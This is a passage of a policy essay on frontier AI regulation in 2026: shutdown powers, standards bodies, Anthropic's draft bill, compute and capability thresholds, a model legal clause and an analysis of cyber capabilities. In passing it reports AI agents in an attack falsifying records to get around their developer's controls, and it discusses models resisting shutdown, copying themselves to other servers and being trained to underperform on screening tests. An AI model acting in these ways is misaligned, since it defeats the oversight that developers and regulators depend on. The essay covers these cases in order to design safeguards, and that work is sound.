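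Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* reports that developers would have to plan with their cloud providers how to stop training, disable agents and cut off access. Independent testers would check whether a model could resist or copy itself to other servers. The developer would have to contain a problem first, and the state would step in only if the developer failed or refused. Models already running on independent outside servers are hard to disable, according to the report.

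A halt is useful only if someone notices the danger. OpenAI did not trace the July attack to its own agents until a week after it ended, so an emergency power would not have stopped it. The proposed reporting rules might have helped more. They would require developers to report any loss of control, even if nobody was hurt, and would cut the deadline for reporting most critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours. If the unauthorised messages that OpenAI's staff saw in late May counted as a loss of control, the state would have known about them more than a month before the attack.

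None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with it on incident reporting and shutdown authority. Wiblin expects companies to challenge any resulting law by arguing that it violates free speech or due process, or that California is trying to govern beyond its borders. The record up to June 2026 is also discouraging, since CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills had failed while modest ones close to existing industry practice became law.

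### An industry-funded standards body

US officials had no procedure for stopping an AI model when they decided to stop two in June. TechCentral reports that the commerce secretary placed Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls days after their launch, because researchers at Amazon had got around one of Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic had to disable both models worldwide, for nineteen days according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). The company argued that weaker rival models could do the same things, and complained that the negotiations to restore access had no set rules or procedure. Officials relied on existing export control law, but they stretched rules for physical goods to cover an online service.

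In July, Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, proposed a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American securities firms under government oversight. AI developers would pay for it, and independent technical experts would hold most seats on its board. It would test frontier models from any country for dangerous cyber and biological capabilities and for deception. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, a model would have to pass them before its developer could offer it in the United States. The heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI welcomed the plan within a day or so.

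Such a body could update its tests without waiting for a legislature, and companies would know the criteria before a launch. But its tests would come just before release, so they would not have covered the unreleased model in the July attack. The government would also keep its export-control powers. The R Street Institute, a think tank, had warned that the June order was now "a standing policy tool" that officials could use against any inconvenient company.

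Tom Wheeler, a former head of the US Federal Communications Commission, objects that a voluntary standard is only a suggestion. He argues that the international financial bodies cited as models worked because members who ignored them faced real penalties. Hassabis's reply is the planned second stage, when passing the tests becomes compulsory. That stage would need a change of government policy, because the president's order of 2 June rules out mandatory licensing or clearance of models before release, according to National Law Review's *White House Issues Executive Order Targeting Frontier AI Models* (2026). Wheeler's criticism stands unless the law sets a date for the second stage.

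The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is a still weaker arrangement. President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed it on 29 September 2026. It commits the companies to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). On paper this combines regulation of the company with outside verification, but no court can enforce it and the auditor needs no state licence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, welcomed the Accord but argued that a single company breaking voluntary commitments could endanger the public, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). The Accord might get companies used to outside auditors before a law requires them, but by itself it fixes none of the failures.

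### A federal agency that can block a model

Amodei wants government to have the power to stop a model. In his June essay, *Policy on AI Exponential*, he says that Anthropic promoted transparency laws because nothing stronger seemed possible, but that Claude Mythos Preview has since made the risks undeniable. He bases his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which inspects aircraft designs before the aircraft may fly commercially.

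The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework, the proposal that accompanies the essay. It would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would publish a risk report at least every six months and hire an independent evaluator. The Indian Express' *Anthropic wants tougher AI rules, new safety framework seeks stronger government oversight* adds that the evaluator could state publicly whether it agreed with the company's conclusions, and that fines would depend on global revenue and rise with repeated violations. Because a developer must meet the compute condition as well as a financial one, a rich company with an unusually efficient model could be exempt. Anthropic therefore proposes to review the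 criteria every year and eventually replace the compute criterion with one based on capability.

The draft bill that Anthropic later showed to a few congressional offices would give the government much narrower powers than the comparison with aviation suggests. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only if it posed a "foreseeable, imminent risk" of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Automated research, one of the four risks in the June framework, would not be grounds for blocking a model.

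Báo Gia Lai's *Anthropic đề xuất cơ chế đình chỉ các mô hình AI* describes the procedure. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department. Developers could pay them, but the payment could not depend on the result. An evaluator who found one of these dangers would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment, and the department could then ask a federal court in Washington to suspend the model.

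California's law already uses similar figures, 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, to define the catastrophic risks a developer must plan for. Anthropic's draft instead uses such figures to limit when anyone may stop a model, and it doesn't specify how probable the harm must be. Whether a 10% chance of 1,000 deaths qualifies could depend on how a judge reads "foreseeable" and "imminent".

Aircraft makers have to show that a design is safe, whereas under this draft the government would have to show that a model is dangerous. A model in the zone of ambiguity would therefore stay on the market. California's plan divides the burden of proof better, placing it on the developer for routine compliance and requiring compelling evidence only for an emergency halt.

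Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft did not contain everything the company wanted, and that some of its ideas were too new to put into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, the blogger thezvi grants that nobody expects a circulated bill to be its sponsor's ideal. But he considers it a very bad sign that Anthropic offered this one as a template, because this suggests the company is content with a compromise he finds unacceptable.

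The strongest argument against any blocking power is that an administration could use it against companies it dislikes. The export-control order makes this fear realistic, but it also shows that officials who lack a proper procedure will act without one. Requiring an evaluator's findings and a judge's approval would make abuse harder, and Anthropic's draft would bar other federal agencies from suspending models on their own.

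### Slowing everyone down together

In September 2026, Amodei called for the industry to "pace the frontier". ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (2026) lists three steps: independent evaluators who work inside the companies, coordination between companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. The proposal addresses safeguards that no company can adopt alone without falling behind its competitors, because none of them loses ground if they all stop to improve their security.

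Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking antitrust law, and the chair of the Federal Trade Commission was openly suspicious of Amodei's request for a waiver. He had some reason to be, because a joint slowdown could also protect the leading companies from newcomers. Congress could avoid the problem by setting the pace itself, since companies would then be obeying a rule without having to make a deal with one another.

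Amodei's proposal of 30 November moves in this direction, with five rules that he wants in law:

1. Developers assess the risks of training a model and using it internally, as well as of releasing it.
2. Government bodies or licensed third parties test the most advanced models.
3. Evaluators get the same kind of access as a company's employees.
4. Developers wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve future ones.
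5. The government may block training or operation if capabilities pass certain limits without a matching improvement in safeguards.

Anthropic had promised a "regulatory ladder", a set of policies that become stricter as risks grow. It does not appear to have published one under that name by the beginning of December, and these five rules are the closest thing to it. A ladder must specify which capability triggers each duty. The five rules form at most two rungs. The first applies assessment, testing and access rules to every frontier developer, and the second adds waiting periods and possible blocks for more capable models.

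The effect of the waiting period depends on how much each generation of models helps to build the next. Suppose a developer needs 120 days per generation and can't start on the next one without the latest model. A wait of 60 to 90 days would then stretch the cycle to 180 to 210 days, reducing the pace to 57% to 67% of what it was. Anthropic plans to try a wait of 14 days, which would leave the pace at about 90%. These are the largest possible effects, because the developer would keep working with its older models during the wait. The wait would also give evaluators time to find problems before they could carry over to later models.

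California's report contains a pacing measure too. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors without human input. Wiblin explains that companies would report quarterly how they divide their computing power, and the state could limit the share used by AI systems doing AI research. A cap on the share still lets the amount grow. If a company may use 20% of its computing power this way and its total triples in a year, the permitted amount also triples. A regulator who wants to slow this research would have to lower the share every year or cap the amount. Wiblin notes that Becerra did not mention the cap when he welcomed the report.

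President Trump rejects pacing and argues that China could catch up if American companies slow down. Amodei's answer is to block shipments of chips and chip-making equipment to China and end China's remote access to data centres, so that the United States keeps a large enough lead to proceed more cautiously. Whether this works depends on how large the lead is and how quickly copying erodes it. Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the weights of American models. If so, developers would have to secure the weights before their lead could give them much extra time.

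### New instruments and a new paradigm

Peter Hall's distinction between settings, instruments and goals shows how large each of these changes would be. Frazier's additions, licensed verifiers, a standards body and a blocking agency are all second-order changes because they add new instruments but keep the old goal of product safety. This is clear from the comparison with the FAA, which does not tell aircraft makers how fast to improve their designs.

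Ball and Ramakrishnan call their proposal "an alternative paradigm", and the label is partly right. Using a spending threshold to trigger the usual duties for models would only be a new instrument. Anthropic's framework, which combines compute, revenue and spending, comes close to that. If the law also governed how a company vets its staff, guards its secrets and organises its board, the basic object of regulation would shift from a product to an organisation, although the goal would be the same.

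Pacing is third-order when it limits progress even though the developer's own product is safe. A 14-day wait for extra tests isn't third-order, because it still serves product safety. Amodei's fifth rule could be either kind, depending on whose safeguards have to keep up. If only the developer's count, it is a strict product-safety rule. If hospitals, banks and other developers must also be ready, a company with a safe model might have to wait for them, which would make the rule third-order.

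A regulator should therefore require more evidence before adopting the stronger forms of pacing. The Hugging Face attack is enough to justify duties during testing and internal use, including verifiers with access to unreleased models as well as rules for the company. The case for limiting progress rests on safeguards that may not be achievable and on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had nearly doubled in speed. State help with security might still make those safeguards achievable, so short waiting periods are a sensible first step. They impose little burden, and a government can lengthen or drop them as it learns more.

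### What Congress could pass after the elections

The November 2026 elections made new federal rules more likely, but Democrats still need Republican votes to pass them. According to Wiblin, the Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so a united Democratic party would need four Republicans. Overriding the president's veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, so it would need 11 Republican senators and up to 40 Republican representatives. Wiblin thinks 60 Senate votes for an AI bill are probably possible, but he does not see a supermajority for rules strong enough to slow development.

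Of the bills proposed so far, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026 is closest to the verification approach, because it would require transparency, independent audits and security tests for frontier systems. The AI Incident Reporting Act would make the Commerce Department tell congressional leaders about serious incidents. Other members of Congress have proposed heavy taxes on AI companies, a pause in frontier development and a cabinet department for AI. In November, CalMatters still described a lack of federal AI rules. Bills that the outgoing Congress does not pass by 3 January 2027 lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

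A federal law could also weaken state rules by overriding them. Mother Jones warned that Anthropic's draft might prevent states from passing stronger laws, and Cimino promised to revise that part. By 30 November, Amodei wanted federal law to set a minimum that states could exceed. Wiblin thinks an override is practically impossible before the new Congress meets and unlikely afterwards.

Narrow measures have the best prospects. Wiblin expects wide support for better protection of model weights and stronger export controls, and perhaps for whistleblower protection, incident reports and shutdown plans. Members of Congress could fund CAISSI, the federal body he expects to regulate AI, through a defence or budget bill that the president can hardly veto. Congress can also question company staff under oath without the president's consent. For the next year or so, the federal government is therefore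 more likely to add to existing law than to replace the regulatory approach, and a binding system of licensed verifiers would probably have to start in California.

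## Writing the change of approach into law in advance

Legislators who expect AI to keep changing can write a law whose requirements change with it. They can attach stricter duties to a condition that no model meets yet, so that the duties begin when one does. They can also let an agency change the condition, or require the agency to report on whether it should change. A condition that brings new duties into force is a trigger. Whoever drafts a trigger has to decide what to measure, how much to leave to officials, whether to publish the threshold, and how a company can stop being subject to the duties.

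### The EU has the power but no deadline

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", which officials can assess with benchmarks and other technical tools. The Act presumes a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, so officials don't have to test every model first. The developer of a model above this threshold can argue that it poses no systemic risk. According to the Commission's *Article 52* page, the model stays in the class if the Commission finds the argument too weak.

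The Commission can also designate a model that is below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It must consider criteria including the number of parameters, the quality or size of the training data, and compute (Better Regulation, *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, 2024). The developer may later submit a reasoned request for reassessment, so a designation can be reversed.

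This division is sensible. The automatic part uses compute, which is easy to count, and leaves the developer, who has the evidence, to argue for an exception. The discretionary part covers models that are more capable than their compute suggests.

The Act also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art, and this summer's amendments left that duty in place. But the Act sets no deadline, so the Commission can put off a decision for years. This power also covers only which models belong to the class, so the Commission cannot use it to remove the exclusion for testing before release. Closing the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed therefore requires new legislation.

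The Act has no further levels within the systemic-risk class. The Code of Practice that accompanies it asks developers to define risk tiers themselves. Developers can then adjust the tiers as they learn, but two companies may put the same capability in different tiers.

### Three American states have a deadline but no power

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 use almost the same definitions. A company is a "frontier developer" if it uses more than 10^26 operations to train a model, and a "large" one if it and its affiliates had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Most of the duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to large frontier developers. SB 53, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards the total, so a developer can't stay under the threshold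 by moving compute to the later stages of training. The bill does not mention the compute that a large model uses to write training data for a small one.

A fixed compute threshold covers more models every year. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, but that analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

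Revenue is easy to check from a company's accounts, and the test spares small firms. But revenue measures what a company can afford, not how dangerous its models are, and it lags behind their capabilities. If a well-funded laboratory sells nothing in 2027 and earns $3 billion in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer only in January 2029, however capable its models were in 2027. New York's original law would have covered such a laboratory because it applied to companies that had spent more than $100 million on compute for frontier models, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. It also set a lower threshold of $5 million for a model derived from a larger one with similar capabilities. In 2026 legislators replaced the spending test with California's revenue test, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains.

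California twice considered letting officials update the definition, but neither attempt gave them that power. In 2024, a State Assembly committee proposed amendments to SB 1047 that would have let a state agency change the definition starting in 2027. The governor vetoed the bill, partly because he wanted a framework that could "keep pace with the technology itself". An early version of SB 53 would then have given the Attorney General a similar power, but legislators replaced this with a request for a yearly report, according to an Assembly analysis.

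The Department of Technology must deliver the first report by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can know before training that the law will cover it, how simple the definition is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These criteria favour compute and revenue over capability, because nobody can test a model that hasn't been trained yet. Even if legislators act on the report at once and the change takes effect a year later, time horizons that double every four months will have grown eightfold by then.

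New York asks for yearly reports with recommended updates from 2028, and Illinois from 2029. New York's new AI office can also add reporting duties by regulation for companies the law already covers. But the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives the office no express power over the definitions, so it probably can't extend the law to other companies.

Legislators have a good reason to keep the power to define "frontier model", because an agency with that power could bring thousands of small firms under a law not meant for them. A legislature could limit that risk by letting the agency move the compute threshold only within a range, say between 10^25 and 10^27 operations.

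One part of the state laws does adjust without a vote. All three require frameworks to define capability thresholds, which the developer can set in several tiers. A large developer that breaks its own framework can be fined, so its duties become stricter whenever a model reaches the next tier. But the developer can rewrite the tiers, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

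### Incidents as a trigger

A law can also impose requirements after something has gone wrong. In the three states, a developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days in California and 72 hours in the other two, but the incident does not trigger stricter safeguards.

The definition is narrow. A loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury, and a cyberattack only if the harm is on the scale of 50 casualties or $1 billion. The Hugging Face attack met neither condition. It might still count under the heading for models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, because some of the agents had falsified records. But the deception must also show "materially increased catastrophic risk", and OpenAI could have disputed that it did.

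Incidents are a useful backup trigger because nobody has to predict them. But if they were the only trigger, the new rules would take effect too late, and a developer that faces heavy duties after each reported incident has a reason not to look for them.

### A line set by the NSA

President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, uses a secret capability test. It gave several agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for testing the cyber capabilities of AI models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, which models are "covered frontier models". The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".

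Developers take part voluntarily. They can ask whether a model in development is covered. If it is, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the government helps choose. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

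The order also bars reading this section as authorising mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, but it does not ban licensing itself. Congress could still pass a licensing law, and officials can use other powers, as they did later in June when they put two Anthropic models under export controls. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) calls the order voluntary in form but notes that it builds "significant institutional architecture". A later law could make the order's tests compulsory rather than create new ones.

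The five designs differ most in who can move the line:

| Law | What triggers the duties | Who can move the line | Is the line public? | Way out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 operations, or designation | The Commission | The number is; designation takes judgement | Rebut the presumption or ask for reassessment |
| SB 53 (California) | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | The legislature, with yearly advice | Yes | Revenue falls below the limit |
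| RAISE Act (New York) | The same | The legislature, though an office can add reporting duties | Yes | The same |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | The same | The legislature, with yearly advice | Yes | The same |
| Executive Order 14409 | Designation after a classified test | The NSA director | No | Don't take part |

### Should the line be secret?

Keeping a test's tasks secret makes the test harder to game. A developer that wants to avoid extra duties wants a low score. Suppose a benchmark has 100 hacking tasks, extra duties start at a score of 60, and a model can do 70 of the tasks. A developer that knows the tasks could train the model to fail 15 of those 70. The model would score 55 and still be able to break into networks that aren't in the test. Publishing detailed hacking tasks may also help criminals.

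On the other hand, a developer can't plan a release around a threshold it doesn't know, and the public can't tell whether the NSA has changed the threshold or treated two companies differently. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA director both sets the standard and applies it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, act as assessors, while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. The paper also recommends that the government publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

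Such assessors would be independent of the developers but less independent of the government, because the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, already pays for their work. They could still find technical errors, which would be most of their job under the proposal.

Secrecy achieves little while the scheme is voluntary, because a developer that wants to avoid designation can choose not to take part. Secrecy would offer more protection if the test became compulsory, but it would also be more unfair, because a company could break the law by crossing a threshold it had never seen.

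Separating the test tasks from the threshold would resolve much of the dispute. A government could publish what a model must be able to do to be covered and keep the test network secret, just as learner drivers know which skills the examiner will check but not which route they will drive.

It could also publish a simple screening threshold, such as an amount of training compute or a score on a short public test, while keeping the full tests classified. Most developers would then know that their models are well below the threshold and don't need to be submitted. Developers above it would know that they must submit their model, but not how it will score on the full tests. Developers could easily game a public threshold, so officials would also need a way to require testing of models that fall just below it.

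### Hooker's case against compute

People already disagreed in 2024 about whether compute is good enough even as a screen. Sara Hooker, then head of the AI developer Cohere's research lab, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that compute is a poor guide to risk. Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024) summarises her case for policymakers. Cohere had an interest in the question because it sells models that such thresholds might cover.

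The primer argues that thresholds work well in medicine and aviation because a low birth weight or a short distance between an aircraft and an obstacle is directly related to harm. Compute is related to harm only indirectly, through a model's capabilities. More compute doesn't always make a model more capable, since better data, better architecture and improvements after training also matter. In 2012 Google used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats in images, and a year later other researchers solved the same task with two cores and four graphics chips. A more capable model isn't always riskier, because the risk also depends on who uses it and for what.

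The primer's other main evidence is that many small models beat larger ones. Meta's Llama-3 8B, for instance, outperformed Falcon 180B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because training compute also depends on how much text a model is trained on, so a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute to train.

Events over the next two years supported Hooker's main point, most clearly when GPT-5 beat GPT-4.5 with a smaller final training run. She also objected that regulators would overlook present risks because existing models were unlikely to meet the thresholds. That objection is out of date, and the worry in Europe now is that the threshold covers too many models. Legislators have partly addressed her complaint that nobody had defined how to count operations, since the state laws now specify which stages of training to include.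 They kept compute as a measure, but the states combined it with revenue, and the EU lets the Commission consider other criteria. The primer had suggested complementary measures and thresholds that change over time.

### What experts said about thresholds

The disagreement over compute also shows up in the largest survey on the subject, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) invited 379 experts, and 166 took part in September and October 2024. Most of those invited belonged to the OECD's network of AI experts, and the rest were AI researchers from universities, companies and non-profits. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Every question was optional, and about 115 people were still answering at the end.

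| Statement | Mean agreement |
|---|---|
| Compute alone should not decide whether a risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute should identify systems that need closer scrutiny | 0.68 |
| Some thresholds should be defined by compute | 0.28 |
| A developer that crosses a capability threshold should add safeguards | 1.23 |
| A developer that crosses one and lacks adequate safeguards should pause | 0.83 |
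| A developer that crosses a red line should pause | 1.27 |

In this survey, a red line is a capability that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. The paper's examples include an AI system's ability to copy itself without human approval and its ability to carry out a seriously damaging cyberattack on its own. Support for a pause is stronger at red lines than at capability thresholds, perhaps because crossing a red line leaves no other response.

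The statement about defining some thresholds by compute divided the experts most. Private-sector respondents slightly disagreed even with using compute to decide which systems need scrutiny (−0.17), while the others agreed (0.79). Only about 25 respondents worked in the private sector, so that gap is a rough estimate.

The experts agreed most strongly (1.56) that outsiders should be able to verify a threshold. This counts against a fully classified threshold, although the experts also worried that a measure stops being good once people aim for it (1.20), which is the argument for hiding the tasks. They also agreed that the limits of current evaluations make capability thresholds hard to set and apply (1.21).

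The survey paper notes that asking how thresholds should work, not whether they are a good idea, may have nudged people towards approval. The survey also took place just as the first reasoning models appeared, so opinions of compute may have fallen since. Even so, the results fit a two-stage trigger in which regulators use compute to decide whom to examine, then capability to decide what those examined must do.

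### A model clause

The clause below uses the earlier threshold of two computing graduates taking over a defended company network. Its figures are illustrative, and it assumes that a law already requires developers to test their own models and publish the results.

> 1. **Screen.** A developer notifies the authority within 7 days if a model, in training or in use, (a) has taken more than 10^26 operations to train, including those other models used to write its training data, (b) solves at least 30 of the 100 tasks in the authority's public screening test, or (c) has entered a computer system without its owner's permission. The developer runs the screening test every 60 days during training and before any internal use. Models that work together count as one. The authority may require a full test of any other model if it gives written reasons.
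> 2. **Full test.** The authority assigns a licensed evaluator, who receives a version of the model without refusal training. Thirty teams, each made up of two computing graduates who have never worked in security, each get 40 hours with the model to take full control of a defended company network. The model is below the threshold if at most two teams succeed. The authority keeps the network secret.
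> 3. **Deadline.** The evaluator reports within 60 days of the notice. If the developer causes a delay, the model counts as over the threshold until there is a result. If anyone else causes the delay, the interim duties end after 90 days unless a court extends them.
> 4. **Interim duties.** Until there is a result, the developer keeps the model inside the company, runs it only on isolated systems, records what it does and reports any escape within 48 hours.
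> 5. **Full duties.** If the model is over the threshold, the developer offers its hacking capabilities only to verified defenders. A licensed verifier gets access to the model, and to its successors from the start of their training.
> 6. **Appeal.** The developer has 14 days to appeal to a panel of experts with security clearance, who decide within 30 days. The duties stay in force unless the panel suspends them. The panel may order one retest with 30 new teams. After a retest, the model is below the threshold if at most six of the 60 teams succeeded.
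> 7. **Review.** Every 12 months the authority either changes the screen or publishes its reasons for keeping it. It may move the compute figure between 10^25 and 10^27. It lifts the restrictions on a model once they no longer reduce the danger.

The fifth paragraph contains the change of approach. After the trigger, an outsider checks the models instead of the developer, and the duty begins in training instead of at release. Legislators would have agreed to this while the danger was still hypothetical, so nobody would have to pass a new law in the middle of a crisis.

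The rule of two teams in 30 puts the burden of proof on the developer. A model exactly at the threshold, with which one team in five succeeds, would pass as safe only about 4% of the time. A model that helps graduates no more than the tools of January 2025 did, when fewer than one team in 50 succeeded, would pass at least 98% of the time. The drawback is that models between these two levels can fail even though they are below the threshold. A model with which one team in ten succeeds would pass only 41% of the time.

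Each full test takes 2,400 hours of the graduates' time. Testing the 30 models that analysts expect above 10^26 operations by 2027 would take 72,000 hours, which is feasible. Testing 200 would take 480,000 hours and 12,000 graduates, so the authority would have to raise the compute figure well before 2030 and rely more on the screening test. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running their laws, which take effect in January 2027. A similar levy could pay the evaluators, so that none depends on payment from the company it is testing.

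The clause has a review but no expiry date. An expiry date would force legislators to reconsider it, but a divided legislature could let a working safeguard lapse by failing to agree. The more likely problem is that the restrictions stop protecting anyone once equally capable models are freely available, and lifting the restrictions on individual models deals with that.

### How a developer might game it

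Suppose a developer wants to sell a strong hacking agent without taking on the full duties. It could train the model with 8 × 10^25 operations, just under the limit, but the model would probably still do well on the public screening test. So the developer trains it to fail those tasks, and it solves only 22. The authority can check for this by rewriting the tasks at the same difficulty. If the model solves 60 of the new ones, the gap is a good reason to call it in.

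The developer might instead divide the work between a model that plans attacks and another that writes the code, each harmless by itself, but the clause counts them as one system. Keeping the model for internal use doesn't avoid the screen either, because the screen applies before internal use.

Retests are a less obvious way for a developer to avoid the rule. If the developer could demand a new trial after each failure, a model exactly at the threshold would have a 20% chance of passing at least one of five trials. If only one retest is allowed and the results of both rounds are combined, the model's overall chance of passing stays below 8%.

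The clause as drafted would let a developer submit an early version of the model, pass, and continue training it without being tested again. Legislators should add that a result covers only the version tested, and that the developer must give notice again if it increases the training compute by more than a tenth or if the model solves five more screening tasks. Without these thresholds, every small repair would require a new test, and developers might put off fixing security flaws.

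Outright lying is harder to prevent. Outsiders can only estimate how much compute a training run used, and a break-in that nobody notices triggers nothing. The verifier can't help, because its access begins only after a model has crossed the threshold. The authority would have to rely on random inspections of training records and on employees who report what they see. SB 315 will protect those employees from retaliation once it takes effect.

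## Worked example: cyber capabilities in 2026

Between April and September 2026, the US government forced two AI models offline and delayed a third because of their cyber capabilities, and OpenAI declared that a fourth had reached the company's Critical level. Officials and companies made most of these decisions quickly and with incomplete evidence, so it is fairest to judge each one by what people knew at the time.

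### April: the first completed attack

The year's first important evidence came from the 32-step simulated attack, which Claude Mythos Preview completed in 3 of 10 attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model, never completed it. AISI found that Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time in separate expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

Completed attacks can appear suddenly even if a model's reliability rises smoothly. If the 32 steps were equally hard and independent of one another, a model that finishes 30% of its attempts would succeed at each step with probability

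p = 0.3^(1/32) ≈ 0.963

A model that gets about 96 steps in 100 right is good, but it need not be a new kind of machine.

The assumption is a simplification. A model with this success rate would get through about 18 steps on average before its first failure, but Mythos Preview averaged 22. If equally hard steps produced an average of 22, the model would finish 46% of its attempts, not 30%. The mismatch is probably because some of the later steps are harder than the rest. A model can also retry a failed step until it reaches its limit on text, so one mistake does not always end an attempt.

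Ten attempts is also a very small sample. If the two models had been equally good at finishing, Mythos Preview would still have got all three completed runs by chance about 10% of the time. The difference in average steps and the results of the expert exercises make luck a less likely explanation.

For an attacker, a 30% success rate may be nearly as good as a much higher one, because five independent attempts would succeed at least once 83% of the time. In a real company, the failed attempts might alert someone, but AISI's network had no defenders to notice them.

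### Kind or degree, on the April evidence

Of the four tests for a difference in kind, the model most clearly met the one for replacing a human on whom a rule relied. Screening users' requests had been good enough partly because a skilled person still had to finish the attack, but in three runs the model finished it itself.

It was less certain whether the model opened the pathway to new people. AISI had given Mythos Preview access to the network and told it what to do, and nobody had measured how far a beginner would get with it. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial, commissioned by AISI, of how much AI helps lower-skilled attackers. Its 157 participants had finished by January 2026, so the trial could not show what Mythos Preview would add.

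Some evidence pointed to a new pathway to harm. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2026) noted in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing* that the model had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. But finding a flaw is easier than turning it into a working attack on a defended system, and AISI had not tested whether the model could do that.

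The fourth test is whether a safeguard fails no matter how much of it is applied. Ordinary network defences were not failing in this way in April, and AISI still recommended security updates, access controls and thorough logging. The change was therefore one of degree for a company protecting its own network, but probably one of kind for a developer that relied on screening requests.

Sceptics could accept all this and still deny that capabilities had jumped. Dean Ball thought Mythos Preview was about on trend, while Anthropic called the model's benchmark scores a "striking leap" over those of Opus 4.6. In April there was no good public way to decide between these views.

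### A restricted release without a threshold

An official who wanted a written threshold in April could have used OpenAI's Critical level, which is roughly the ability to break into many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The evidence was not enough to tell whether Mythos Preview had reached it.

Anthropic withheld general access to the model because it saw a danger, although none of the thresholds in its Responsible Scaling Policy required it to do so. A comment on the forum post *Anthropic is really pushing the frontier what do I think* quotes the model's system card, where the company explained that the decision "does not stem from" that policy.

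Anthropic made the model available only through Project Glasswing, a programme for defenders. The programme had about 50 initial partners, eleven of which Anthropic (2026) named at the launch on 7 April, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. By 2 June, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their software, and the company was adding about 150 organisations.

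Glasswing changed the safeguard from screening users' requests to choosing who could use the model. That fits the April evidence well. Most of the named partners make or maintain software that millions of others run, so a flaw they fix is fixed for everyone who installs the update. However, a count of flaws found does not show how many the partners had fixed. Anthropic also decided alone who qualified for access.

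### May: a faster trend and a second developer

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave the sceptics' claim a better test. The institute estimates the length of the hacking tasks that the best models complete 80% of the time, measured by how long the tasks would take an expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 every 4.7 months. At the first rate, the length would grow nearly threefold in a year, and at the second, nearly sixfold. Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then went well beyond both trends.

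AISI did not claim that a new trend had begun, because two models could be an isolated break. Its tasks had also become too easy for anyone to measure reliably how far above the trend the models were. Only six tasks took an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, although AISI allowed it far less text than on the 32-step attack.

Results outside cybersecurity gave the sceptics more support. AISI calculated from METR's data that the doubling time for software tasks was 4.2 months without Mythos Preview and 4.0 months with it. Ball's description therefore fits general software engineering better than it fits hacking.

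The institute had also tested a newer version of Mythos Preview:

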